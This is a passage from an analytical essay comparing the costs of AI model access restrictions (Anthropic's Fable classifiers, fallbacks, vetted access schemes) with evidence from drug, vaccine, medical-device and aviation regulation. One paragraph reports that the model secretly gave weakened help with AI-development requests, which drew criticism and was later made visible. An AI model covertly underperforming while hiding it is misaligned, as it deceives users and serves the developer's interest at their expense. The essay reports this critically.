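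Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are very likely harmless. This safety margin makes it harder for a disguised harmful request to get through. Fable's margin was much larger than that of any earlier model, and at first it covered almost all of biology.

Anthropic then widened the limits on hacking. Before Fable returned on 1 July, the company trained a classifier to stop the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, and found that it worked in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, though Anthropic did not publish how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users were complaining about restricted coding and about basic biology questions that Fable would not answer. Anthropic had chosen the launch safeguards itself, but it built this classifier in response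 to a government order, which makes the classifier one of the few limits on access that outsiders can trace directly to government action.

Fable 5 began answering more biology questions in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85 percent in testing. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms or study for a biology course. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research.

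In August Anthropic applied the 85 percent figure to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it applied the figure only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The September description could be true even if the classifier had hardly changed for researchers. Anthropic also counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something outside its intended scope. A vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus is within that scope, so blocking it does not count as a mistake, even though the researcher is as harmless as a student asking an elementary question.

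In Anthropic's comparison, the hacking safeguards on Fable 5.1 intervened about 60 percent less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Some of the reduction came from a change in the rules, which let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write programs that exploit them. The previous safeguards presumably included the classifier added before 1 July. If so, part of the reduction only reversed the earlier widening of the safeguards.

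A coding test gives some idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent with its safeguards running, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9 percent. The five-point gap is partly due to chance, and it probably understates the loss on blocked tasks, because an Opus model completed those and its results counted toward Fable's score.

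How much a user loses in a fallback also depends on which model answers instead. Blocked biology questions went to Opus 4.8 in June and to Opus 5 by August. Anthropic said that Opus 5 came close to Fable's intelligence, so a student whose question fell back in August may have noticed little difference. The gap should be wider in the blocked subjects, because Anthropic chose Opus 5 as the fallback partly because it is weaker at biology.

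### Restricting access to avoid a delay

Anthropic wrote in its August post that it released Fable with such broad limits because waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". Starting with a classifier that blocked almost all biology let everyone else use the model while the company refined the classifier. This is the clearest documented case of a developer choosing restricted access over a later release.

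The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. At an assumed 100 Fable sessions a day, and ignoring the suspension in June, waiting for the new classifier would have prevented 5,900 sessions. Launching with the broad limits sent at most 5 percent of sessions to a weaker model, or 295 of the 5,900, and those users still got an answer. Measured by total use, restricting the model reduced access far less than delaying it would have.

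Biologists were no worse off than under a delay, at least at first, because they could use Fable for everything except biology. But a company that earns nothing from a model until it is released has a stronger reason to finish the safeguards than one already selling the model to nearly everyone else. Twelve weeks after Fable's launch, professional biology was still off limits to the public, and the alternative had only its first few participants.

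The estimate of weeks or months is Anthropic's own, and it makes an unpopular decision look better. It may also be too short, since user complaints after the launch helped show what the classifiers were blocking by mistake. If so, a full delay would have kept the model from users even longer than Anthropic estimated.

A study of release dates alone would suggest that safety work hardly delayed Fable. It would miss much of the burden, which came from limits on the model's use.

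### Other reasons to limit a model

A shortage of computing power explains Anthropic's usage credits and OpenAI's message caps, but not the restrictions on particular subjects. A company that only wanted to save computing power would not allow a request for a long novel while blocking a short question about a toxin. Fallbacks save some computing power, but only a little, because they occur in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

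Scarcity is a more plausible reason for the April restrictions, because Mythos Preview was expensive to use and Anthropic might have struggled to serve the public. But Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in free use for Glasswing, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A company very short of capacity would more likely have sold it.

Some limits are clearly meant to prevent copying, since Anthropic lists distillation among the things its classifiers look for. It argues that a copied model could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards. A copy would also compete with Claude, so Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to prevent copying. Anthropic added further restrictions with Fable 5.1, including one on how new developer accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. It said it would extend this restriction to all accounts with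 later models, which would affect software built by a small number of customers.

The commercial motive looked stronger in another case. Anthropic disclosed in Fable's 319-page safety report that the model would give deliberately weakened help with building advanced AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's. Dean Ball wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

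Anthropic apologised within a day and made the limit visible, but kept it. This limit is harder to separate from Anthropic's self-interest than any other limit based on subject, and *Behold Mythos!* compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing programs on Windows.

Some critics suspected that the restricted launch was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. The timing also raised suspicion, because Anthropic filed confidentially for its public offering shortly before it launched Fable.

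Outsiders did get to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI then combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. It put GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, two to three months ahead of the trend. Some people had seen little difference between the two models because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

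Most of those benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing had paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

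So the danger Anthropic described was real for exploiting flaws but doubtful for finding them. The company's later rules roughly match this distinction, allowing Fable 5.1 to find flaws but not exploit them. This suggests that the original limits were broader than necessary, as one would expect from a cautious company with little experience of such a model.

Marketing doesn't explain why Anthropic kept frustrating paying customers for months after the launch, or why it let its safeguards lower Fable's published test scores, though the company surely knew that a real advance can also be good publicity. OpenAI's terms are also evidence against a purely commercial motive, since neither a purchase nor a contract guarantees a place in Daybreak.

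### Who goes without

Foreign organisations have the weakest position, because vetting cannot get them into a scheme that admits only Americans. They still get some protection when a Glasswing member repairs widely used software, because a hospital in any country benefits from installing the update. But nobody else is likely to check a hospital's own programs and network settings.

Small firms can pass an identity check but may not qualify for the higher tiers. A freelancer cannot apply for Daybreak Red. A start-up that is admitted can use Daybreak only for its own authorised work and cannot build it into a product for customers, though OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that. Large security companies such as Cisco and SentinelOne were working with OpenAI by May. Such schemes can give established firms an advantage even when the developer charges everyone the same.

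With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all business traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect misuse. A law firm or bank that had promised its clients not to let anyone store their data would have had to stay with an older model. In September, Anthropic exempted eligible customers while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud servers.

Biologists probably lose the most per person from restricted access. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source tools for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a first step in developing many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic calls typical. A researcher outside the verification programme can use the same tools with an Opus model and may recover part of the difference. Anthropic also offers scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project,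 but biologists and chemists could spend them only on Opus-class models. Its grants for research on rare diseases came with the same restriction, although Anthropic allowed for exemptions.

These losses hardly affect the average. If one user in a hundred is a biologist and all of the biologists' sessions fall back, they add one percentage point to the fallback rate, and Anthropic could still truthfully report that more than 95 percent of sessions ran normally.

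### Whether open-weight models fill the gap

People whom a developer turns away can download an open-weight model without an application or nationality check. Open-weight models seem to be a reasonable substitute for finding software flaws. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 was one of the weaker models that matched Fable on the tasks that led to its suspension. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one, and neither result covers advanced exploit development, where Mythos stood out.

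Open-weight developers sometimes limit dangerous abilities too. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, giving up some hacking ability for safety.

Moonshot's method restricts everyone equally. Anthropic can switch off a classifier for a hospital it trusts, but Moonshot can't offer a verified defender a more capable version of its released model unless it has kept one privately. Either a defender or an attacker with enough data and computing power could train the missing skills back in.

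*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that American limits give other countries a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive suppliers. A foreign security team that cannot get Mythos, for example, may well settle for Kimi. Each customer who goes elsewhere also weakens the case for the limits, because the developer loses a sale and can no longer see how that customer uses AI.

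## Evidence from medicines, vaccines and medical devices

For most of a century, governments have made companies test medicines before selling them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the safety of new drugs since 1938 and their effectiveness since 1962. Economists have used that record to measure how such rules affect prices and launch dates, so their estimates are much firmer than any based on a few months of AI reviews. But some results depend on features of the drug market that the AI market lacks.

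### The cost of a new drug and its price

Drug companies often defend high prices by pointing to the cost of research. The best-known estimate comes from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which drew on a survey of 10 companies about 106 randomly selected drugs. The companies spent an average of $1.4 billion for each drug that won approval, including spending on drugs that failed. The paper then adds the returns investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 10.5 percent a year. These forgone returns bring the total to $2.6 billion and make up about 45 percent of it.

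NCPA's *Drug Research and Its Discontents* lists the usual criticisms of the estimate, including that the survey data are confidential, that the drug industry funds the research group, and that tax breaks are ignored. Wouters, McKee and Luyten avoided the confidentiality problem by using public records for 63 of the 355 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2018. They found a median cost of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion, according to Center for Biosimilars' *What does it really cost to bring a new drug to market*. Their sample has better data on small companies and rare diseases, while the survey covered more large companies, according to Healthcare Economist. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the mean cost at $173 million for the successful drug alone, $516 million including failures, and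 $879 million including both failures and the cost of capital.

These totals differ by a factor of three, but the difference may matter little for prices. Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, compared the research costs of 60 drugs with their list prices at launch for a standard treatment. The correlation was practically zero (−0.02), and it was also close to zero for the 20 drugs with data on prices after discounts. By contrast, drugs for rare diseases cost about fifteen times as much as the rest, after adjustment for other characteristics.

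By the time a drug is ready to sell, the company has already spent the research money and cannot get it back. This sunk cost, like the fixed costs in the earlier examples, does not change the most profitable price. If insurers will pay up to $10,000 for a year's treatment, the company charges that much whether the drug cost $500 million or $2 billion to develop.

Research costs matter earlier, when a company decides whether to start developing a drug. If the costs look too high, patients go without the drug instead of paying more for it. A study of approved drugs cannot detect this effect.

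The main objection to the 2022 study is that research costs are hard to assign to a single drug, and errors in measuring them would hide a real link with prices. The sample is also small, and the results are compatible with a price about a fifth higher for each extra $1 billion of research spending. Even that would be a weak link for an industry that justifies its prices by its research costs.

### How approval made old drugs expensive

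Regulation can still raise drug prices a great deal by reducing the number of sellers. Hundreds of old drugs had stayed on the American market without modern review. In 2006 the FDA started its Unapproved Drugs Initiative and told the makers to apply for approval or stop selling. As an incentive, a company that won approval could get several years of exclusive rights.

One of these drugs was colchicine, a centuries-old remedy for gout. The maker of a branded version called Colcrys ran a one-week trial on 185 people and received three years of exclusivity in 2009, according to RheumNow's *Colchicine Approval Took a Huge Toll on CMS* (2020). The FDA ordered the unapproved versions off the market the next year. The price rose from 9 cents a pill to $4.85, according to a study by Kesselheim and Solomon summarised in *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines*. A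 one-week trial cannot have cost enough to explain a fiftyfold increase. The maker could charge that much because it no longer had competitors.

Ly, Giuriato and Song (2023), in *Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years*, followed Americans with gout who had insurance through an employer. The average price of a colchicine prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011, but the patient's share rose only from $7.37 to $39.49. Colchicine use fell by 17 percent in the first year and by 27 percent over the period to 2019. Emergency visits for gout rose by about 40 percent, which suggests that some patients went without effective treatment. The study has no control group, so other changes in medical care might explain part of the long-run figures. Those changes can hardly explain the price increase, because the price had been stable for years and jumped just as the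 FDA removed the cheap versions.

The price also stayed high after the three years of exclusivity ended. One of the researchers who studied the drug noted in Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) that patents on Colcrys run until 2029.

Colchicine was an extreme case. *Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices* (Mezher, 2017) describes a study by Gupta and colleagues of all 34 groups of unapproved drugs that the FDA had targeted by 2015. In the 26 groups with price data, the lowest wholesale price rose by a median of 37 percent from the two years before the FDA acted to the two years after. For ten individual drugs that went through approval, the median increase was 122 percent. The share of groups with shortages rose from half to almost three quarters after the FDA acted, and the median time in shortage rose from 31 days to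 217.

Only two of the 19 groups that gained an approval needed new clinical trials, so the cost of testing cannot explain most of these increases either. Gupta's thesis, *Generic Drug Policy In The U.S*, attributes them to the fall in the number of manufacturers. Later research by Gunter and colleagues fits this explanation. In a sample of eight drugs that patients take themselves, the median number of manufacturers fell from 5.5 to 3 within five years of approval, according to Healio's *FDA’s Unapproved Drug Initiative decreased market competition* (2021). Prices rose for five of the eight, by a median of 157 percent.

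These are before-and-after comparisons, and some old drugs would have become more expensive anyway as makers left the market for other reasons. The FDA objected that the critics counted only the costs. *FDA drug safety program is adding billions to US healthcare spending*, from Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a statement in which the agency accepted that prices might rise for a while but said that approval substantially reduced the risk to patients. This is fair for drugs whose dose or purity nobody had checked, though the agency got little new clinical evidence in return. The government ended the initiative in November 2020, citing higher prices, and the FDA later moved to restore it.

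### What lawsuits did to the price of a vaccine

Vaccines provide a rare direct measurement of how legal risk affects a price. In the early 1980s American parents began suing over brain damage that they blamed on the pertussis (whooping cough) part of DTP, a childhood vaccine that also protected against diphtheria and tetanus. Companies sold another version, DT, which lacked the pertussis part but cost nearly the same to make. Manning realised in 1994 that the difference between the two prices could therefore be used to estimate the cost of the lawsuits.

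*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2009) describes and extends Manning's results. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 73 cents and a dose of DT 71 cents. The gap stayed about the same until 1982, when the number of lawsuits rose sharply. By 1986 the gap had reached $14.04, and liability accounted for 96 percent of the price of DTP by Manning's method.

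Congress responded with a compensation fund that opened in October 1988. People who believe a vaccine has injured them must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer. The fund has a list of known side effects, and someone who develops one of them within a set time does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose pays for the awards. At first the government set the tax at the expected cost of injuries, which was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. Since 1998 it has been 75 cents for each disease a vaccine covers.

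Manufacturers then cut their prices. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, Lederle told a government commission in 1990 that it had lowered its price for DTP from $11.40 to $5.41 because of the fund and the fall in lawsuits. With the tax, buyers paid $9.97, or 13 percent less than in 1986, so the tax offset about three quarters of the price cut. Philipson and colleagues used other price lists and found that the price including tax had fallen much more by 1995, by 64 percent. The price of DT rose slightly over the same period, which makes a general fall in production costs an unlikely explanation.

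Manning's method attributes the entire price gap to lawsuits. If the suits also discouraged competitors from making DTP, some of the gap was extra profit for the companies that stayed. Lederle also wanted the fund to continue, so it had a reason to credit the fund with its price cuts. Merck raised the price of its measles, mumps and rubella vaccine from $15.15 to $24.11 between 1986 and 1990, although the fund covered that vaccine too. A lawyer for Merck said the company had never added a liability premium.

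Still, the price of the DTP vaccine rose when the lawsuits began and fell when the compensation fund replaced them, while the price of the DT vaccine hardly changed. This is good evidence that buyers pay for legal risk when each extra dose carries a similar chance of a claim.

Philipson and colleagues found no sign that vaccines became less safe after 1988. They explain this by arguing that the FDA already required more safety work than the threat of lawsuits would have prompted, so lawsuits only added cost. This explanation applies only where a regulator sets and enforces a standard that strict.

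### The drug lag after 1962

The 1962 law that introduced the effectiveness requirement also removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's reviews and gave the agency control over clinical trials. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed, then projected that relationship forward. The projection was about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, almost the same as before, but the actual number was 16.

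Peltzman concluded that the law caused the whole fall. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. According to a 1976 summary in Reason's *Spotlight*, weaker competition raised drug prices by about $50 million a year in total, while the net cost in illness and death from missing drugs was $300 million to $400 million. By his estimate, the loss of access therefore cost at least six times as much as higher prices, though these figures depend on his model and Reason is a libertarian magazine.

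That model is weak because it has only 15 yearly observations and attributes everything unusual after 1962 to the law. The easiest discoveries might have run out, or companies might have become more careful after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe. A comparison with Britain helps test both explanations, because Britain had the same science and the same scare but a more permissive system. The United States introduced 13 percent more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961 but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971, according to data from the pharmacologist William Wardell that Peltzman cites. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971.

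The comparison with Britain is strong evidence that the law delayed drugs or kept them out, though the law probably did not cause all of the fall. It is less certain that patients were worse off. Britain also had more toxic reactions to new drugs, as one would expect given that it introduced more of them.

The lag lasted for decades. *The drug lag*, a later comparison of the two countries, found that the United States was on average 1.9 years behind from 1978 to 1982 and again from 1983 to 1987. The lag ranged from 0.8 years for drugs against infections to 5.1 years for respiratory drugs, so the average is a poor guide to the delay for any particular group of patients.

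### Paying for a faster review

In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs. The agency hired more reviewers with the money and agreed to deadlines for its decisions. The fee is now more than $4 million for an application with clinical data. Companies supported the system because earlier sales were worth far more than the fee.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, a 2008 paper by Philipson, Berndt and two co-authors, tested whether the public gained too. It estimated how much sooner the fees brought drugs to market, and what the earlier sales were worth to companies and patients. The combined gain was $14 billion to $31 billion, which the paper converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, it counted drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. On the most pessimistic assumptions, patients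 lost 56,000 years of life because of these drugs.

Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is therefore more than twice the highest estimate of the harm. But the benefit estimate is based on what buyers spent, and spending is only a rough measure of health gains when insurers pay most of the bill. The harm estimate leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on the market.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, also from 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the two months before its review deadlines. The odds that a company would later withdraw one of these drugs for safety reasons were 5.5 times the odds for drugs approved at other times. The FDA was also more likely to add its strongest warning to these drugs later.

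Few drugs are withdrawn, so a handful of cases could change this result. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data in the same journal. The deadline may not be the cause, since reviewers take longest over drugs with doubtful safety records, and those drugs would cause more trouble whenever the FDA approved them. The two studies are compatible, because faster review could save many lives overall even if a rushed decision at the deadline causes some deaths.

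### Medical devices and published guidelines

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, published in 2017, compared FDA review times for the first high-risk medical device of each kind with those for later devices of the same kind. Review of the first devices took 34 percent longer, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay of that length costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely than large ones to introduce the first device of a kind.

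The extra wait had little to do with how new the technology was. It shrank once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device, which suggests that much of the delay came from officials and companies having to work out what evidence would be enough. But the guidelines may not have caused the drop, because the FDA may publish them just when it has become familiar with a device and would have reviewed the next one faster anyway. The comparison also leaves out pioneers that gave up before approval, so it may understate the burden on pioneers.

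In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied the opposite change. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and occasionally moves a type of device to a class with lighter requirements. Rogers compared these types with similar ones that were not moved. After a move, more companies entered the market, innovation increased and the prices of medical procedures using the devices fell. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and for some types they fell.

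Rogers suggests that lawsuits explain the fall in injuries. According to Philipson and colleagues, the Supreme Court has ruled that full FDA approval can protect a device's maker from suits under state law. A company that no longer needs such approval also loses that protection, so it has a stronger reason to make its device safe. Nearly the reverse happened with vaccines, where the fund removed most lawsuits and the FDA's standards remained.

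The FDA chose which devices to move, presumably ones that years of use had shown to be fairly safe. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effects of loosening the rules for a new product whose dangers nobody understands yet.

Evidence from generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones, also suggests that regulatory barriers raise prices. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that many more makers entered the market and consumer prices fell after the government eased the barriers to generic drugs in 2017. The paper finds that easier copying also discourages companies from inventing new drugs, but that consumers gain more from the competition than they lose from having fewer new drugs. This conclusion depends on a model of the industry. The higher entry and lower prices were observed, but they might have other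 causes too.

### When low prices delay a launch

Drugs can launch late in a country for reasons other than safety rules. Danzon, Wang and Wang studied 85 new drugs in 25 countries in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (2005). Companies launched 73 of the drugs in the United States and 64 in the UK, but only 26 in Portugal and 13 in Japan. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller expected markets got fewer drugs and waited longer for them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in income.

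A drug company may prefer no sales in a small country to sales at a low price, because other governments might use that price to set their own, or traders might buy the drug there and resell it where prices are higher. Kyle's *Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies* found in 2007 that companies delay launches in countries with price controls, and are less likely to launch elsewhere once they have entered a low-price country.

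Countries with price controls also differ in how they approve drugs and how doctors prescribe them, so neither study fully isolates the effect of price controls. Japan, for example, often required companies to repeat trials on Japanese patients. But the pattern matters for any comparison of launch dates, because a company waiting for a better price may well blame the regulator for the delay.

This problem is smaller for AI. No government sets the price of tokens, so price controls cannot explain why some AI products reach Europe late.

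### How far the comparison holds for AI

The large price increases for old drugs are a poor guide to how current AI laws affect prices. Colchicine became expensive because the government removed every competing version and gave one company exclusive rights. No AI law gives the first developer to comply a period of exclusive sales, and frontier models have no close equivalent to a drug patent, since several rivals can match a model within months. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule that forced open-weight models off the market. The remaining developers could then raise prices, especially for the ordinary work on which open-weight models now compete.

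Insurance also made the drug price increases possible. Patients paid only about a fifth of the new price of colchicine, and most kept taking it. A software company that buys tokens usually pays the whole bill itself and can switch to another developer in an afternoon. Some employees with a company account are more like insured patients, since they choose the model and their employer pays. But the employer can switch suppliers much more easily than a patient can switch from a drug that works.

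The finding about research costs should apply better to AI, because testing before release is also a sunk cost. If even $1 billion of research has no clear effect on the price of a drug, a few million dollars of testing is unlikely to affect the price of a model. But vaccine buyers did end up paying for a cost that came with every dose. The equivalent costs for AI are those of classifiers and claims, which grow with use.

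The vaccine evidence does not show that AI developers should get the same legal protection as vaccine makers. That protection seemed harmless because the FDA already enforced a high standard of safety. The three American state laws let developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that no longer feared lawsuits might do less safety work.

Delay is harder to compare because the scales are so different. Drug trials take years, and companies must complete most of them before they can sell anything, while AI reviews in 2026 lasted days or weeks. The cost of capital made up almost half of DiMasi's estimate, but for a one-month wait it would be less than 1 percent. On the other hand, 30 days is less than 1 percent of the twelve years of protected sales a drug may have, but more than 40 percent of the sales period of an AI model that a newer version replaces after ten weeks.

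For users, however, drug delays do more harm than delays to AI models. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment for a disease may have no alternative, whereas someone waiting for a new model can still use the previous one. Some patients died because of the 1.9-year drug lag, while a month without the newest model mostly means some inconvenience and lost productivity.

Stern's result about guidelines is probably the most useful for AI policy. Frontier developers are like the pioneers in her study because each new model has abilities that officials have not reviewed before. If AI reviews work like device reviews, replacing the unpublished US framework with clear public criteria would shorten the wait without lowering the standard, and would help small developers most.

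User fees could address a different cause of delay, a shortage of reviewers. If a $4 million fee shortened the wait by ten hours, a developer whose model brings in $10 million a day would recover it. Fees would not remove the risk that Carpenter and colleagues describe. An official with 30 days to examine a model may find something worrying on day 28 and have to choose between approving it anyway and missing the deadline.

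## Evidence from aviation

Aircraft, like medicines, normally need government approval before a company can sell them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of a new aircraft, then the manufacturer's system for producing copies of it, and then each finished aircraft. The FAA has too few engineers to do every check itself, so it lets employees of large manufacturers do many of them on its behalf.

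Aviation also provides evidence on lawsuits over products sold decades ago and on the time customers lose to safety checks, both of which are harder to study in medicine.

### Lawsuits over old aircraft

In 1978, American companies shipped about 18,000 aircraft for general aviation, meaning civil flying outside the airlines. In 1994 they shipped 928. The makers blamed much of the decline on lawsuits, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. From the 1960s, courts increasingly held companies liable for defective products even without proof of negligence. Makers could be sued however old the aircraft was, so the family of someone who died in a 1985 crash could sue over an aircraft built in 1946.

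The industry's yearly cost for claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. In 1987 the three main makers of single-engine aircraft, Beech, Cessna and Piper, put this cost at $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft built. By then Beech and Cessna had stopped most production of these aircraft. Piper went bankrupt in 1991, according to the trade publication AIN (2024).

All these cost figures come from the industry. The cost per aircraft is also misleading, since it was high largely because sales had already collapsed. AIN puts shipments in the mid-1980s at about 2,500 a year, so $210 million came to about $84,000 per aircraft. Spread over the 18,000 aircraft shipped in 1978, the same sum would have been less than $12,000 each.

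Many of the claims also concerned aircraft sold long before. A maker owed that money regardless of how many new aircraft it sold, just as Anthropic owed its settlement with authors regardless of how much people used Claude. In theory, such a debt does not raise the price of a new aircraft, but it can drive the maker out of business. Only possible future claims over the new aircraft itself add to its marginal cost.

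The average price of a new single-engine piston aircraft, the kind private pilots usually fly, rose from just over $25,000 in 1975 to nearly $112,000 in 1990, about doubling after inflation. GAO attributes part of this increase to liability.

But there were other reasons for sales to fall. There were recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy aircraft. Fuel and maintenance became more expensive. Buyers could also choose from thousands of used aircraft built in the 1970s, which can fly for 30 years or more, or build a new one from a kit. From 1989 to 1992, more newly registered single-engine aircraft were built from kits than by the traditional makers.

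In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years after delivery. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Some of the growth came from the strong economy of the late 1990s and from fractional ownership, in which companies buy shares in a business jet.

The Act probably did more for piston aircraft, which had suffered most from the lawsuits and gained little from the demand for shared jets. Piston aircraft shipments rose nearly fourfold, mainly because Cessna resumed production. Before the Act, Cessna had promised more than 2,000 piston aircraft a year, according to the magazine Aviation Consumer, but GAO reports that it shipped only 3,000 in total in roughly its first five years back in the market.

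Supporters of the Act had also expected prices to fall, but the average new piston aircraft cost $220,000 in 1999, compared with $162,000 five years earlier. After inflation, that was a rise of 25 percent. Manufacturers told GAO that they were selling more advanced aircraft than before, which makes the two prices hard to compare.

The Act also reduced the expected liability on a new aircraft only modestly, because the claims it barred were many years away. If an aircraft flies for 28 years with the same expected liability each year, the Act removes the last ten years, or more than a third of the total. At a 10 percent interest rate, those years make up only about 12 percent of the liability's value on the day of sale. The Act helped makers mainly by protecting them from claims over aircraft they had already sold, which should have affected whether they stayed in business more than the prices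 they charged.

Liability may also have kept some products off the market. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that one company abandoned an electronic ignition system in 1988 solely because of the legal risk, although cars had used such systems for decades. The system was reaching the market after the Act passed. AOPA had campaigned for the Act, so this is an advocate's example, but it describes an effect of liability that would not show up in prices or legal bills.

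### What happened to accidents

Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that older aircraft became less likely to have accidents once their makers' liability ended, although one would expect removing the threat of lawsuits to make aircraft more dangerous. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on his own blog, Marginal Revolution.

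The age limit made the effect unusually easy to isolate. A maker can do little to improve an aircraft it sold 18 years ago, so its safety work stays the same when the aircraft passes the limit. But the owner loses the chance of compensation from the maker, and so has more reason to be careful.

Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the study, compared aircraft that lost coverage when the Act passed with younger ones that kept it, and found a fall of about 11 percent. A separate comparison, of aircraft that turned 18 in the following years, gave almost the same result. The effect disappeared when the economists tested 1987 as a false date for the Act. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 suggested a fall of about 15 percent, but that could have been due to chance.

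Owners retired some old aircraft and flew much less at night, when crashes are more often fatal. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The evidence on seat belts and flight plans comes from accident records, which are a biased sample because careful pilots have fewer accidents. The economists therefore also looked at only the accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, since the pilots in those accidents should be closer to a random sample.

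Liability may still improve safety despite this result. The study could not measure whether makers designed new aircraft less carefully after 1994, and makers still faced lawsuits for an aircraft's first 18 years. The study also concerns a product whose users have a lot of control over the danger. Pilot error causes more than two thirds of general aviation accidents, according to GAO.

High liability costs can make people less safe by leading them to keep using old products. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, estimated that an ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. High prices also led more people to buy homebuilt aircraft, which have more accidents. Nelson and Drews attribute the ageing to a 775 percent rise in liability expenses from 1976 to 1986. That figure probably comes from the industry, which reported a rise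 of exactly that size, from $24 million to $210 million. If recessions and the supply of used aircraft caused much of the fall in sales, they also caused much of the ageing.

### What certification adds to a price

Instruments that do the same job offer the best comparison of a certified and an uncertified product. Owners of homebuilt aircraft may install instruments that the FAA has not approved. In 2016 the electronics company Garmin offered them its G5, a small screen that shows the aircraft's attitude, speed and altitude, for about $1,200. Later that year it began selling a version for certified aircraft at about $2,150.

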